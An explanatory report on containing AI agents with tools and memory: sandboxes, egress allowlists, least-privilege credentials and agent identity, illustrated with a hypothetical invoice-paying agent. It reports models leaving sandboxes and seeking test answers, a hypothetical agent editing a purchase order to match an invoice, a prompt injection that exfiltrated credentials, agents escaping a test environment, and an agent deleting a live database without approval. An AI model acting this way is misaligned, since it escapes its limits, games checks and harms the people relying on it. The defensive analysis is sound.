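# Containment and governance of frontier AI agents with persistent memory and external tools

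## What is a frontier AI agent, and what does it mean to contain one?

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools and reading the result before choosing again. Frontier agents use the most capable general-purpose models, trained by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These agents write and run code, operate other programs, hold passwords and keep notes from one session to the next. Containing an agent means limiting what it can do through controls that operate outside the model and hold regardless of what the model decides. This poses the engineering problem of setting limits that still leave the agent useful, and the political problem of getting the companies that train and sell agents to apply them.

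Containment mattered much less for chatbots. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the chatbot of a few years ago as a system that took a question, ran it through the model once and returned an answer, with no outside loop and no lasting memory. A bad answer could mislead a reader, but the reader still had to act on it. Developers have since put models into lasting workspaces with files, terminals, browsers and permissions, where the model's output is itself an action with side effects.

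### From model to agent

A language model on its own only turns one text into another. It cannot open a file or send money. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, does these things on its behalf. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, places a loop at the heart of every agent. In outline it runs like this:

1. The harness puts together a text for the model, with standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool.
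2. The model replies either with an answer for the user or with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the inputs for it.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it or refuses it.
4. The harness adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies with an answer and no tool call.

A tool is any outside function that the model can call in this way, such as a shell for typing commands, a browser, a database, or a payment system. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines a tool-calling agent as a language model with a list of such tools. A connector is software that links the agent to an outside service, and many connectors follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Most services also require a credential, such as a password or a digital key, to show that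 the caller is allowed to use them.

Memory also requires software, because the model retains nothing between calls. The harness resends the text each time, and since a model can take in only a limited amount of text, the harness also has to manage what to include. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) mentions that OpenAI learned some of its methods for this from users' bug reports. Persistent memory is information that the agent writes to a file or database so that the harness can load it in a later session.

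The third step of the loop matters most for containment, because that is when the model's text takes effect in the world. In *Agentao*, Jin and Jiao (2026) describe a harness built around this step, in which the model only proposes actions and the host computer's software authorises them. The harness provides a place to apply rules and a record of what happened there, though Jin and Jiao do not claim that it formally guarantees safety.

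Where the parts run also matters. In many designs the harness shares a container (a walled-off portion of a computer) with the files the agent works on, so code the agent has written runs beside the credentials. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service that runs the harness separately from the code. The code runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, processes and networks a program can reach. The service allows only additions to the session log.

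Harnesses also change over time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the company's engineers added resets to the harness. The paper warns that such fixes become outdated as models improve. A safeguard in the harness is therefore part of software that its developers keep rewriting.

### An agent that pays invoices

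Suppose a wholesaler with four hundred suppliers uses an agent to process its invoices. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, look up and edit suppliers and purchase orders in the company's database, and prepare payments in the bank's system. It can also write notes about suppliers, and the harness loads these notes at the start of every session. The mailbox, the database and the bank's system each require a credential.

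A packaging firm sends an invoice for €4,200. The model calls the mailbox tool, and the harness returns the text of the invoice. The model then calls the database, which holds a purchase order for the same amount and the firm's bank account number. The figures match, so the model calls a tool to prepare the payment. Finally, it writes a note that this supplier has begun to bill monthly. When the next invoice arrives in four weeks, that note will already be in the model's input.

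The wholesaler's instructions, the supplier's invoice and the agent's own old notes all reach the model as text. An accounts clerk knows without thinking that a supplier's letter is not an order from the boss, but a model has to infer this and sometimes gets it wrong.

### Training, supervision and containment

The model's developer can train it to behave well, for example to distrust instructions in an invoice. A clerk can supervise the agent by approving each payment, or a monitor (software, often another model) can supervise it by reading its actions and raising alerts. The wholesaler can also contain the agent, for example by having the bank refuse any payment to an account that is not on a list the agent cannot edit.

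Training shapes what an agent tends to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports how often hidden instructions succeeded against one model, Claude Opus 4.7, in a test by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt worked about 0.1% of the time. With a hundred attempts, each adapted to the last, the attacker succeeded between 5 and 6% of the time. Those are strong results for a defence of this kind, but anyone who can send the wholesaler an invoice can make that many attempts.

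Supervision depends on a reviewer noticing bad actions. People who approve many requests start to read them less closely, which engineers call approval fatigue. An automatic reviewer does not tire, but it also lets some bad actions through.

The bank's list works the same way even if somebody has fooled the model or the clerk isn't paying attention, because it requires no judgement about the particular payment. For the same reason, it allows every payment to a listed supplier, including one for goods that never arrived, which only supervision or a well-trained model might catch. The usual advice is therefore defence in depth, which means layering several safeguards so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. One layer can also partly replace another. For example, Anthropic gives developers a ready-made container for its coding agent so that the agent can run unattended, without approval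 for each step.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's engineers sort the dangers by their origin: the user, the model or an outside attacker.

User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. A clerk at the wholesaler, tired of a check that holds up payments to new bank accounts, tells the agent to skip it. A dishonest clerk enters an invented supplier and tells the agent to pay. Defences inside the model are weak here because they are built to follow what the user intends, and an instruction the user typed looks normal.

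Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Suppose an agent has to clear a queue of invoices and is allowed to edit the database. When an invoice comes in €300 above its purchase order, the agent raises the figure on the purchase order to make the two match. Anthropic has seen milder versions of this in its own models, which have left a sandbox to finish a task and looked for the answers to a coding test. The company's engineers are not sure the problem will fade as models improve, because better models misread fewer situations but are also better at finding routes that no one thought to forbid.

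Outside attackers reach the agent through what it reads or through the software around it. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. For example, a forged invoice might contain hidden instructions to replace a supplier's bank details. If the agent copies the false details into its notes, it will read them again next month. Outside attackers also use ordinary break-ins, such as an attack on the harness or a connector.

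After a wrong payment, the wholesaler may find it hard to tell which of these happened, but the cause matters less for containment than it might seem. If the bank credential never enters the sandbox, no dishonest clerk, over-eager model or forged invoice can make the agent reveal it from there.

### Likelihood and damage

The usual way to put a number on such dangers is to multiply how likely a failure is by how much damage it would do:

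risk = likelihood × damage

Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Some invented figures for the wholesaler show how the two factors can move in opposite directions. In its first year, the agent may only read invoices and draft a list of payments for a clerk to enter. The chance of a serious failure that year is 10%, and the worst case is €5,000 of wasted work, so the risk is at most €500. In the second year, a better-trained model lowers the chance to 1%, so the wholesaler connects the agent to an account that holds €2 million. The risk is now up to €20,000, forty times the earlier maximum, even though a serious failure is ten times less likely.

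Containment reduces the other factor. If the bank caps the agent's payments at €10,000 a day and someone notices a failure within the day, the limit falls to €100, even though the model and its access to the account are unchanged.

Because the formula uses the blast radius, and most failures do far less damage than that, it gives an upper limit on the expected loss rather than a forecast. It also treats a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing €2 million as equal to a certain loss of €20,000. A company with €2 million in the bank would be foolish to do the same, since it could lose all of its money. Some damage also can't be measured in euros, such as a leak of bank details, which nobody can undo. These are mostly reasons to give more weight to the size of the worst case and less to the average.

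Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. They say better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the blast radius, or the damage a failure could do, keeps growing as the models become more capable and gain more access. They conclude that the gains justify wide use as long as products can be made safe. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has a commercial interest in claiming these gains. Its admission about the blast radius runs against that interest, so it is easier to believe. The company has also acted on this concern at least once, when it judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too large for release in April 2026.

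### Confinement, least privilege and the AI box

The problem of running an untrusted program is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who lets somebody else's program work on private data. The customer can see if the program produces wrong results, but there will generally be no sign if it passes the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the "confinement problem" and sorted the possible paths into three kinds. A program might leave data in storage that another program reads later. It might use a legitimate output, such as the bill for the service, whose amount could encode a few bits of the customer's secrets. Or it might use a covert channel, something never meant to carry information, such as the load it puts on the machine.

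Lampson required a confined program to be "memoryless", unable to keep anything from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but Lampson thought that rule "quite impractical" and instead required that any program it calls be either trusted or confined as well.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) treats confinement as part of a general account of who may use what in a computer. Universities still teach its eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a computer security course. The best known is least privilege, by which every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. An agent that only compares invoices with purchase orders, for example, has no need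 to edit the purchase orders. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses whatever nobody has expressly permitted, as the bank's list of accounts does. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, including during start-up and maintenance. Separation of privilege requires two parties to complete an action, as when an agent prepares a payment and a person releases it.

Saltzer and Schroeder did not think that principles were enough. In every test they knew of on large general-purpose systems, users had obtained information they had no right to. They attributed this to the negative form of the requirement. A protection system must prevent all unauthorised acts, and no amount of normal use will reveal one it fails to prevent.

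Neither paper considered that the program might argue with its keeper. That idea came up in later discussions of "boxing", or whether people could safely hold an AI more intelligent than themselves in sealed hardware with a single text channel to the outside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought they could not, because such an AI would persuade someone to let it out. To make the point, Yudkowsky twice played the AI in 2002, in text conversations of at least two hours with a volunteer gatekeeper who stood to gain $10 or $20 by refusing. Both gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky played three more games later, winning one and losing two. The players kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games show that a person can fail as a safeguard, but they give very little indication of how often that would happen.

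Pessimism about boxing still became common. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". It also cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. The proof is less damaging than it sounds because it concerns perfect forecasts of harm for arbitrary programs, and some safeguards don't require a forecast, such as a bank's refusal of payments above €10,000.

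*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) graded ways to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, by how much they burden the developer. Light measures take no more effort than adding a software library. Medium ones noticeably slow the developer's work or the system, and heavy ones severely reduce the system's usefulness, for example by letting it answer only multiple-choice questions. The paper found none of the mechanisms it examined adequate alone, so it proposed layering them, with alarms to detect an escape in progress. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treated "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms.

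Babcock and colleagues envisioned a container for testing AI that would block internet access and keep the AI from storing anything between tests. These conditions are close to those Lampson set in 1973. The invoice agent cannot do its job under either condition, because it needs a network to reach the bank and notes to remember suppliers from month to month. The wholesaler must instead choose which destinations the agent may contact, which records it may change and which notes it may keep after each session.

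## How does a sandbox work, and what can it not stop?

To open a file or send data, a program must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox limits what those requests can reach. When an agent runs a script that adds up a supplier's invoices, the harness starts the script inside the sandbox, and the same limits apply to any program the script starts. Sandbox designs differ in what enforces the limits and in how much software an attacker would have to defeat to get past them.

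### Process sandboxes

The lightest kind of sandbox uses features already in the operating system, Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. The kernel checks each request against a list of permitted folders and refuses any that fall outside it. Commands run at almost full speed because no second operating system has to start.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both work this way on a developer's own computer, with similar default limits. A command can read nearly everything on the machine, including files that hold passwords and keys, but it can write only in the project folder and a temporary one, and it can't contact any outside address until somebody permits it. Claude Code has no built-in list of sensitive files to protect, so Anthropic tells users to list the ones they want protected. Codex's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code's is off until the user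 or an administrator turns it on.

Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands but not the agent's file tools, which follow separate permission rules, or connectors on the same machine, which run with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, with or without prompting the user, depending on the settings. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs without it by default. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks. A separate Anthropic package, still in beta, runs the whole agent inside a sandbox.

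Commands in this sandbox reach the network only through a proxy, a program that forwards permitted connections. Most database drivers don't use proxies, so the scripts run by the wholesaler's agent from the previous section can't query the purchase orders, even if the database is on the permitted list. One documented workaround is to exempt the script from the sandbox, but it then runs with all of the clerk's access, and the agent may be able to edit it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a safer arrangement, in which the agent calls a tool and a service outside the sandbox makes the request. The wholesaler could limit that tool to looking up one purchase order at a time.

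### Containers

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still uses the host computer's kernel. How well the container isolates the program depends heavily on its settings. A strict configuration removes administrator rights, makes the disk read-only, caps memory and filters system calls, which are the program's requests to the kernel. Docker, the most common container software, blocks about 44 system calls by default. The remaining calls go straight to the shared kernel, where a flaw could let the program escape.

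Software called gVisor reduces this exposure by intercepting system calls and handling most of them itself, so the program rarely touches the real kernel. The slowdown depends on what the program does. According to Anthropic, pure calculation barely slows down and simple system calls take about twice as long, but a program that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in a healthcare company, reports much less overhead: 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so nobody would notice the overhead. Both sets of figures are plausible, since a coding agent building a large program may open thousands of files and a healthcare assistant only a few.

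*Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter process sandbox for Linux, argues that setting up a container can take more effort than running the 50-millisecond script it confines. It also notes that gVisor can break build tools that rely on unusual system calls.

Neither objection matters much to a wholesaler that handles about four hundred invoices a month. It could run the agent's code in a container on a server, with the invoices in a read-only folder and a disk wiped after each session. Wiping the disk removes anything a forged invoice left there, but it also removes the agent's notes about suppliers, so those have to be stored outside the container.

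### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. Malicious code that takes over this kernel must still defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on Macs, bases its argument on this extra barrier. It accepts that virtual machines isolate better than containers, but leaves open whether they isolate better than a process sandbox such as Seatbelt, because that depends on the attacks considered.

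Virtual machines used to be slow to start. Firecracker, a stripped-down design that Amazon uses to run its customers' code, starts one in under an eighth of a second and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. E2B and Vercel, which rent out sandboxes for agents, also use it. At that speed, the wholesaler could give every invoice a fresh machine. If a forged invoice led the agent to run hostile code, the machine would contain only that invoice and nothing about the other suppliers.

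Full virtual machines on a desktop computer are less reliable and less useful. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by the engineer David Wiesen, explains that OpenAI considered Microsoft's disposable virtual machine for Codex on Windows but rejected it because Codex has to work with the developer's actual files and tools, which a disposable machine doesn't have. The Home edition of Windows also doesn't include the feature.

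A virtual machine also does not stop the agent from misusing tools it is supposed to have. If a forged invoice leads the model to prepare a €4,200 payment to the wrong account, the request reaches the bank through the payment tool, just as a correct one would.

### No network

The strictest option is to remove the network connection. A container or virtual machine without one can't send data anywhere directly, whatever runs inside it. But frontier models mostly run in their developers' data centres, so the agent needs some way to exchange text with the model. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* states that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. A wholesaler that must keep its suppliers' bank details in the building therefore can't do so by sandboxing an agent that uses a hosted model.

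"No network" usually means that the harness calls the model from outside the sealed environment, or that the sandbox has a single channel to a proxy on the host. The protection then depends on how tightly the harness or proxy is limited. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access when they broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can reach shared services.

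In a sealed environment, the invoice agent would have a folder of invoices and a copy of the purchase orders, and it would produce a list of proposed payments for a clerk to type into the bank's system. The agent worked in much this way in the wholesaler's first year. This arrangement is very safe, but it leaves the clerk with much of the job the agent was meant to take over.

### Three designs at Anthropic

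In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers described how three of the company's products use these layers. The claude.ai chat service runs code on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code runs on developers' machines, and Claude Cowork does general office work on a user's desktop.

| | Temporary server container (claude.ai) | Sandbox on the developer's machine (Claude Code) | Local virtual machine (Claude Cowork) |
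|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the limits | gVisor and Anthropic's server infrastructure | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | The hypervisor, with further limits inside the machine |
| What code can reach | Files of the current session only | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing | Folders the user has chosen |
| Start-up cost | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a full virtual machine |
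| What the user must understand | Nothing about the commands | Shell commands, when asked to approve one | Nothing about the commands |
| Main loss of usefulness | No lasting workspace, no access to the user's own files | Some tools fail inside it | A failed start once disabled the whole product |

The engineers' rule is to make isolation stronger where the user is less able to supervise. Developers can read a shell command and judge what it will do, so Claude Code at first asked them before each risky step. When approval fatigue set in, Anthropic added the sandbox, which cut the number of requests by 84%. Office workers can't be expected to judge such commands, so Cowork has a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's approval.

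The table in Anthropic's account gives Claude Code's blast radius as the "local workspace". That is right for changes to files, but it understates the exposure of secrets, because a command may read files outside the workspace by default.

Cowork's first version put the entire agent inside the virtual machine. No program outside could grant an exception, so neither persuasive text nor a careless click could produce one. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working and Claude couldn't help fix the fault. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine, but any code the agent runs still executes inside it. The engineers say this change had little effect on security. They also moved local connectors out, partly because some had to work with programs on the host. Those connectors are now treated like any other software on the computer, and administrators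 must decide which to allow. Inside the virtual machine, a user's chosen folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete, which would suit the wholesaler's payment lists. However, a company's own security software cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

### Egress control

Most useful agents need some network access, and egress control restricts where they can send data. Usually, a proxy checks the address of each outgoing connection against an allowlist and blocks the connection if the address isn't listed.

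In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary email from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt contained instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's own safeguards did not help, because the instructions came from its user. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing connection. The team later discussed the working prompt on the company's internal chat until somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat too. They then added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

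At the wholesaler, the same thing could happen to a clerk who pastes in "steps for the month-end report" from a convincing email. A process sandbox with default settings would let the agent's script read a saved bank password. The empty allowlist would stop the script from sending the password to a stranger, as long as nobody had approved the address and the command stayed in the sandbox.

A second failure got past an allowlist that was working as designed. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so their address was on its list. An outside party reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in a user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic's engineers describe no theft from a customer and don't say when the gap opened. They fixed it with a second proxy,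 which passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the credential issued for that session. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Cowork requests couldn't be distinguished from others at Anthropic's servers. It therefore relies on the protections inside the machine as well as on the machine's outer boundary.

The engineers now call the allowlist a "capability grant", because permitting an address permits everything a program can do there. They had previously thought of it as a filter on destinations. The wholesaler's list might have only four entries: the mail service, the database, the bank and the model's provider. But the mail service will deliver to anyone, so an agent that can reach it with a full-access credential can send the supplier list anywhere. Access to the bank's address might let the agent add a payee and download statements as well as prepare a payment.

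*Sandlock* argues for finer rules that limit the type of request and the part of a site it goes to, so that a program could, say, fetch messages but not send them. For encrypted traffic, this requires a proxy that decrypts and inspects each request, and the customer has to install and manage extra security certificates. Anthropic's standard proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. It relies on the address the program gives, and Anthropic warns that code may sometimes reach a host that isn't on the allowed list.

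A proxy can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs agents in Firecracker machines and gives them only a placeholder credential. A proxy on the host swaps in the real credential for named destinations and deletes it from any reply. The invoice agent could still misuse its access to the bank, because the proxy adds the password to bad requests too. The wholesaler would still need the bank's limits on payees and amounts.

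### Does mature software hold?

Anthropic's engineers report that "the standard primitives held while our own work around them exposed flaws." By standard primitives they mean widely used isolation software, such as gVisor and hypervisors, which skilled attackers have been trying to break for years. They advise others to be wary of anything custom-built.

Their own record offers some support, since the proxy that let the files through was custom-built, as was the code behind three other flaws that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In each of those three, Claude Code acted on material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder, and Anthropic fixed them by making the software wait for that agreement. The engineers report no failure of gVisor or of a hypervisor.

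But the leak through Anthropic's servers is weaker evidence than it looks. The proxy worked as configured, and a mature, well-tested one would have passed the same files under the same rule. The February exercise didn't involve a failure of isolation software of either kind. In both cases the mistake was in what somebody had permitted, which mature software doesn't correct. One company's lack of known escapes is also limited reassurance because, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, normal use doesn't reveal the gaps that would allow one.

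Other evidence counts more directly against the lesson. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the escape route ran through a permitted package service made by another company, and the sandbox's own boundary also failed. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes a tester who tried an OpenAI model trained for security work against ordinary virtual machines and found them "not enough" to contain such an agent. A reader's comment there quotes a better result for Firecracker, in which the agent froze the machine but did not escape. Ordinary virtual machines are as mature as any isolation software. Firecracker differs in that its designers left out most of the simulated hardware, so there is much less to attack.

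Custom work is also sometimes unavoidable. Windows had no built-in feature that suited Codex, so OpenAI had to build its own sandbox. The first version blocked the network by changing settings that programs are expected to follow but can ignore, which is why Wiesen calls them "advisory". The second runs commands under separate Windows user accounts and has the Windows firewall block one of them. This version requires an administrator's permission to install and several more pieces of software, but the blocking is now done by the firewall, a standard part of Windows. So Anthropic's advice to let well-tested software enforce the limits wherever possible is sound but incomplete. For an agent skilled at finding software flaws, the amount of exposed code matters more than its age, and no isolation software can make up for a list that permits too much.

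### Who supplies the sandbox?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the sandboxing that four vendors offered in May 2026. OpenAI came out ahead because its toolkit for building agents included a ready-made isolated environment. Ansari found that Anthropic, Google and Amazon mostly gave customers guidance on building their own. Anthropic, for example, provided a sample container to copy, but no sandbox, with its tools for running commands and operating a computer.

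The contrast is less sharp outside those toolkits. Ansari's own evidence includes a Google service that runs code in a sandbox. Anthropic builds a sandbox into Claude Code, publishes the underlying software for anyone to use, and runs Claude Code's cloud sessions in virtual machines it manages. It also sells Managed Agents, a service in which it runs both the agent and the sandbox. A customer who builds an agent with Anthropic's toolkit and hosts it on their own servers still has to arrange the isolation.

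Supplying a sandbox does not ensure that people use it. A company can require Claude Code's built-in sandbox through central settings. But staff can choose not to use Anthropic's ready-made container, because Claude Code also runs outside it, so a company that wants to require the container has to control what its staff can install.

The wholesaler has no security engineers, so it would do best to rent a hosted sandbox, where the vendor would maintain the hypervisor and the kernel. But no vendor can know that this agent should read mail but never send it, or that it may prepare payments only to existing suppliers. The wholesaler has to write those rules itself, and the bank and the mail service have to offer credentials narrow enough to enforce them.

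## How can an agent's permissions be limited without making it useless?

Least privilege is fairly easy to apply to ordinary software because an engineer can read the code and list the access it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody has that list in advance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If the wholesaler grants too much access, one bad session could empty an account, but if it grants too little, a clerk has to finish every slightly unusual invoice.

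### The usual ways to narrow access

A role is a set of permissions that goes with a job. The wholesaler's database probably has one for accounts clerks, and giving it to the agent takes a minute. Suppose that role has grown over the years to cover refunds, credit notes and new suppliers, none of which the agent needs. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, lists such "entitlements creep" among the reasons that access stays too broad even for people. Writing a new role for the agent takes longer but avoids the problem.

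An allowlist of tools limits what the harness will run. The invoice agent needs to fetch an invoice, look up a purchase order and a supplier, prepare a payment and write a note, but it doesn't need a shell. The design of each tool matters as much as the number of tools. If the payment tool accepts any account number, the agent can enter one from a forged invoice. Designing the tool to accept only a supplier's reference number and look up the account itself prevents this.

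An agent with read-only access cannot change or delete data. Anthropic's engineers write that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to the live system. Read-only access does not prevent leaks, though, because an agent that can read a supplier's bank details can also copy them.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake or theft can do harm. Many services accept a token, a string of characters that stands in for a password. Anyone who holds a copy of the most common kind can use it, and Fisher and Galluzzo note that such tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. A token that expires after one task is much less useful to a thief. One extension to OAuth, the main standard for issuing tokens, ties a token to a secret key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. Another lets a program request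 a narrow permission, such as "prepare one payment of €4,200 to this supplier", instead of the broad "payments" permission an older token would carry. However, the bank has to support these extensions, and the wholesaler can't make it do so.

Spending and rate limits cap the damage an agent can do with access it needs. The bank's ceiling of €10,000 a day is one example. A limit of thirty supplier lookups a day would also help. It would rarely interfere with processing about four hundred invoices a month, which is roughly twenty per working day, but copying the bank details of all four hundred suppliers would take about two weeks.

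### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and says the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reported for Euronews that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided, without asking anyone, to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted more than thirty hours, during which rental firms lost access to customer records and bookings.

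The agent broke a rule against running destructive commands without the user's approval, and afterwards it listed the rules it had broken. The more important failure was that a token the agent found on the developer's machine gave it full control of the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. According to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, called this access "completely unrelated" to the agent's task.

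In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but its process for creating tokens didn't make clear which kind to choose, and the easiest route produced the broadest token. Railway's dashboard also held deletions for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, while its API carried them out immediately. The same API request also made the backups appear to be gone.

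Crane confirmed on the Monday after the deletion that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the main change, a 48-hour delay on deletions requested by programs. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would review how customers choose tokens.

A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the loss whatever the agent decided. The 48-hour delay instead makes the damage reversible and leaves the agent's access alone, so the agent loses almost no usefulness. The wholesaler could make changes to supplier records reversible in the same way, but it couldn't reverse a payment that has left the bank or take back a bank account number that has reached a stranger.

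### Whose permissions does the agent use?

Railway's system accepted the agent's request as it would have accepted one from the developer's own scripts, because the token identified only the account. Fisher and Galluzzo write that people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents, or let agents run under their user accounts.

Suppose the invoice agent logs in as a clerk. This requires no setup, and the agent can't see anything the clerk can't. But it can do everything the clerk can, not just handle invoices. If it misbehaves, the wholesaler has to change the clerk's password to stop it, which locks out the clerk too. The bank's records will also show that the clerk prepared every payment, so the clerk can't prove that a bad payment was the agent's doing, and could blame the agent for a bad payment of their own. This arrangement lacks what security engineers call non-repudiation,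 which means that nobody can credibly deny an action they took.

If the agent has its own account, the wholesaler can switch it off separately, and its actions are recorded under its own name. But a separate account creates a different problem when several people share the agent. An agent that serves both the accounts office and the warehouse needs access to bank details and stock levels, so a warehouse worker might obtain bank details by asking for them. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should decide whether a user may see what an agent has put together from several sources. Broad access is also risky when the agent has a separate account. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, describes official guidance that recommends a distinct identity for every agent but warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments while the audit log looked legitimate.

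Delegation combines the two. The agent has its own identity, acts for a named user and gets only part of that user's access, so the log can record an action as "invoice agent, for this clerk". Claude Cowork does something close to this. The user's credentials stay in the computer's credential store, and each session gets a token with fewer rights, which can be revoked without affecting those credentials. Anthropic's engineers have not settled whether agents in general should have their own identity or inherit the user's, and suggest that the answer may be a blend. Delegation looks like the best choice for the wholesaler if the bank, the database and the mail service all accept such tokens.

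The NIST concept paper proposes a project on exactly these questions, run by the institute's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). It names five areas of work:

- telling agents apart from people, so that access systems can treat them differently
- granting and enforcing an agent's rights
- linking an agent to the user it acts for
- recording actions under the agent's identity
- tracking where prompts and data came from, so that access decisions can take this into account

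The paper proposes reusing existing standards. OAuth would handle permissions, as it already does in the Model Context Protocol, and OpenID Connect would carry identity information. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM creates and withdraws accounts across many systems at once. Next Generation Access Control bases decisions on attributes of the user and the data, and can update its rules in response to events. It comes closest to solving the problem of unpredictable tasks because its rules can change partway through a job, unlike a fixed role.

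The proposal covers agents inside a company, where the company can see and control them, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It would cover the wholesaler's agent but not a supplier's agent that writes to the wholesaler. It sets no requirements, and the planned result is a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

Progress since February has been slow relative to the spread of agents. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a November talk, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to the paper. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence" and means AI), announces a summary of those comments and invites more on a rolling basis. A draft project description is still to come. Drawing on the comments, Fisher and Galluzzo argue in their post that companies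 needn't wait, because short-lived and narrowly limited tokens already exist.

### Fitting the tools to the task

Even a carefully written role can give an agent more permissions than most of its tasks need. The invoice agent needs its payment tool to pay a bill, but not to summarise last month's spending for a clerk. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) measured this excess in OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents. OpenClaw offered about fifteen tools in every session, including a shell, while a summarising task typically used one.

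AgentWarden reads the user's first message and sorts the session into one of six types, such as web research or email. It shows the agent only the tools that type of task needs, and OpenClaw refuses calls to the others. If the type is unclear, which happened in about 12% of sessions, the agent gets a read-only set of tools. A separate component checks every tool call before it runs, using fixed rules and then a small model. A third component learns from the audit log which tools each type of task requires.

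AgentWarden cut the number of tools available for summarising by 73%, to four. To test whether such limits made agents less useful, Sidik and Rokach ran AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that also contains prompt injections. The agent completed 89.7% of 97 tasks with AgentWarden and 90.7% without it, so the limits had almost no effect on how many it completed.

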